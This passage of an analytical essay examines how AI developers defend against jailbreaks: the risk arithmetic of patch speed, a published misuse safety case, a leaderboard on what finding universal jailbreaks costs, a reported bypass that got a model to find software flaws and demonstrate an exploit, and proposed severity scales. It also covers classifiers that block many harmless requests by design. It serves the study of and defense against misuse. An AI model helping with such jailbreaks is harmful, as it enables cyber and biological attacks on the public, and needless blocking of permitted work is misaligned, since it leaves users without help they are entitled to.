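This test used artificial traffic. Each attack began at about 500 detections a day and faded along a curve that Katz and Livshits fitted to the signature's lifespan, so the simulated attackers never returned in response to a fall in a share. Katz and Livshits argue that a defender could respond in time if an attack did return, because recalculating the shares took under two and a half minutes in the vast majority of cases. But with updates every three days, the defender could be up to three days late.

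Unnecessary blocking is harder to remove from a retrained guard model than from a list of signatures, because the developer can't switch off the part of the model that learned to block one jailbreak. The developer has to retrain the guard on examples of what it should let through.

### Losses with no next round

Weighing missed attacks against false positives works when both are common and each does fairly little harm. The theorem on reactive security assumes that no attack is catastrophic, and the following example shows what can happen when an attack is catastrophic.

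Suppose attackers find two new jailbreak techniques a month and use each one successfully 200 times a day until the developer patches it three days later. That gives 24 × 200 × 3 = 14,400 successful uses a year. If each use independently has a chance *q* of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Days to patch | Chance of disaster per use | Successful uses a year | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
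|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 14,400 | 13% | 76% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 4,800 | 5% | 38% |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 14,400 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

The developer in the first row patches every technique within three days, whereas Moonshot left a report unanswered for seven weeks. Even so, that developer has about a three in four chance of contributing to a disaster within ten years.

A guarantee about average loss holds here, but it doesn't help this developer because it doesn't rule out any outcome they care about. The bound for multiplicative weights assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1, and with two filters and 1,000 rounds it allows up to 18.6 units of extra loss. If a disaster counts as 1, that is the equivalent of 18.6 extra disasters. Rescaling the losses so that an ordinary breach counts as 1 and a disaster as a million raises the bound to 18.6 million, which is still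 equivalent to 18.6 disasters.

The developer also cannot learn the size of the risk from its own record. Among 100 developers who each run a 13% risk of disaster in a year, about 87 will have no disaster that year, and their losses will look the same as those of developers who run no such risk. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance per use is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 successful uses without a disaster, which would take about 21 years at 14,400 uses a year.

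As long as the yearly risk of disaster is small, it is nearly proportional to the number of techniques, the uses per day, the days to patch and the chance of disaster per use, so halving any of them roughly halves the risk. Faster patching reduces the days, and blocking a whole dangerous subject can reduce the chance per use. Suppose such a block stops 100,000 harmless requests a day and cuts the chance per use from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. With three-day patches, the block is worthwhile if a disaster is worse than about 275 million blocked harmless requests. If the developer already patches within a day, the threshold rises to about 790 million because there is less risk left to remove.

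The example treats all uses alike. In practice, most people who try a jailbreak are probably just curious, and the risk comes from the few who could do serious harm. How much a patch reduces that risk depends on how long those few need the model's help.

### How much effort a disaster takes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause harm as more than two weeks of work.

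The developer estimates the risk in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that cover what an attempt would require. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given amount of time.
2. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. A separate group of testers measures this, because banning the main group would interrupt its search for jailbreaks.
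3. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they are willing to spend on one, and how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given time with an unprotected model.
4. The developer combines these estimates and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people will spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, the yearly risk is

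*a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards change *p* by slowing the attacker down. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and spends a total of *E*(*r*) days getting past the safeguards for *r* requests. The attacker then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected model would give after *r*/*Q* days.

For example, suppose an attempt needs 100 answers and the attacker can use two a day. Suppose also that people spend 30 days on average before giving up, and that the share still trying falls exponentially.

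| Safeguards | Days needed | Share of attackers who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 19% |
| A ten-day search finds one jailbreak that works for every request | 60 | 14% |
| Each answer takes an extra day of work | 150 | 0.7% |
| A patch arrives every day, and each new jailbreak takes ten days to find | 550 | almost none |

A single jailbreak that works for everything removes most of the safeguards' benefit. Daily patching restores that benefit because each jailbreak then yields only two answers, so the attacker needs 50 jailbreaks. The final harm can't be undone, but the attacker has to beat the defense many times before causing it, and the defender can respond each time. This works only if the patches also stop altered versions of a jailbreak. If an hour's work each day can revive the old jailbreak, the attacker needs only a few more days than with no patches.

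Clymer and colleagues include a 24-hour patching cycle among the safeguards. During testing, they also trigger a patch whenever a tester has gotten three requests fulfilled, because they assume a real novice couldn't benefit from more than three a day. Without these extra patches, a tester who found a jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests before the next patch, and the results would understate how well patching works.

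The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. After release, the testers keep searching for jailbreaks and may also collect them from the internet or buy them on black markets. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, which unlocks everything the safeguards were meant to block. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the jailbreak appeared, because people using it still had to do the rest of the work. A developer who acted within a month would therefore keep the risk below the threshold.

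The three months come from example settings. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak gets wide publicity. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that very cautious values could cause false alarms that needlessly burden companies. They also say this kind of case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause a disaster within days, a month is too long, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

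*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that researches AI security, describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built by combining more than 60 public jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200.

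These figures apply only to combinations of known techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Even $14,200 is within the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so protection has to come mainly from the time and skill the search takes. Attackers can also switch to another model when one refuses, so strong safeguards on one model matter most for tasks that weakly protected models can't do.

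### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic gives its account of what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. The classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests have a deliberate safety margin, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past a classifier usually unlocks one of those requests rather than dangerous behavior. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model,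 knowing this would frustrate users.

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

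For 19 days, the defense against this jailbreak blocked every request to Fable 5. At the same volume of requests, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of them would take more than five years to block as many. Users could turn to other models, so each blocked request harmed them less than it would have if Fable 5 had been the only model available.

Anthropic trained a new classifier before the return and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only the reported technique, and in the rapid response experiments, altered attacks succeeded several times as often as the originals after an update. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the less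 capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Sources disagree about whether the bypass justified any of this. Anthropic says less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It classifies the bypass as minor and says it reached only routine defensive work. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the American response outsized, though Techzine acknowledges knowing very little about the details. It says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code". AI Frontiers cites the case while arguing that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous.

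Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which found easy flaws in one set of programs but might have found harder ones elsewhere. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, though it says that the US testing body CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

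In biology, by contrast, Anthropic removed restrictions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was delaying the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

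Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and consulted outside experts. It generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August 7 update cut how often the system switched to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Users can now ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

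This is the kind of retirement that Katz and Livshits found to be rare, and it came about two months after launch. The 85% figure shows the benefit to users. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it doesn't report how many the old and new versions missed, so outsiders can't weigh that benefit against any loss of protection.

### Which findings need an immediate fix

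After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain);
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
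- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. If immediate action usually required an attack to be under way, the fix would come after the irreversible harm had begun.

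In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. This suits these risks because the chance of a disaster depends on multiplying factors together, and adding scores on such a scale has the same effect. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings, or if a single output is dangerous enough on its own.

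The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would rate as severe if it got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass also had a capability gain of zero and would rate CJS-0. This doesn't independently support the company's view, since Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute. Because the baseline moves, the weakest safeguards also affect everyone's scores. If people can easily jailbreak Grok 4.5 into doing some task, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds little, and its score falls even though the task is no less harmful.

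The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0, reported in November 2026, uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain also limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak scores three for scope if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign, and three for deployment if a novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort. It scores zero for discovery if finding it requires special access or a lot of computing power.

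The Forum says that a rating of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and it expects developers to handle those jailbreaks through their normal policies. Kumari reports that organizations can use the ratings to decide what to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

A severity rating is more useful if it comes with a deadline. Take the developer who faces two new techniques a month, each with 200 successful uses a day, and suppose it wants to keep the yearly risk of a disaster below 1%. The time it has for each patch, counted from the first use, depends on the chance of disaster per use:

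| Chance of disaster per use | Time allowed for each patch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 21 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 minutes |

The criteria for deployment and discovery matter because they affect how many times a jailbreak is used. If only one person knows the technique and uses it once a day, the five-hour deadline becomes about six weeks. Publishing the technique can shorten the deadline just as sharply, so reporters have a reason to keep a serious jailbreak confidential until the developer has a fix.

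At 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to detect the first use and deploy a patch in less time than a reviewer needs to read a report. Protection has to be in place before anyone finds such a jailbreak, as it was when Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked.
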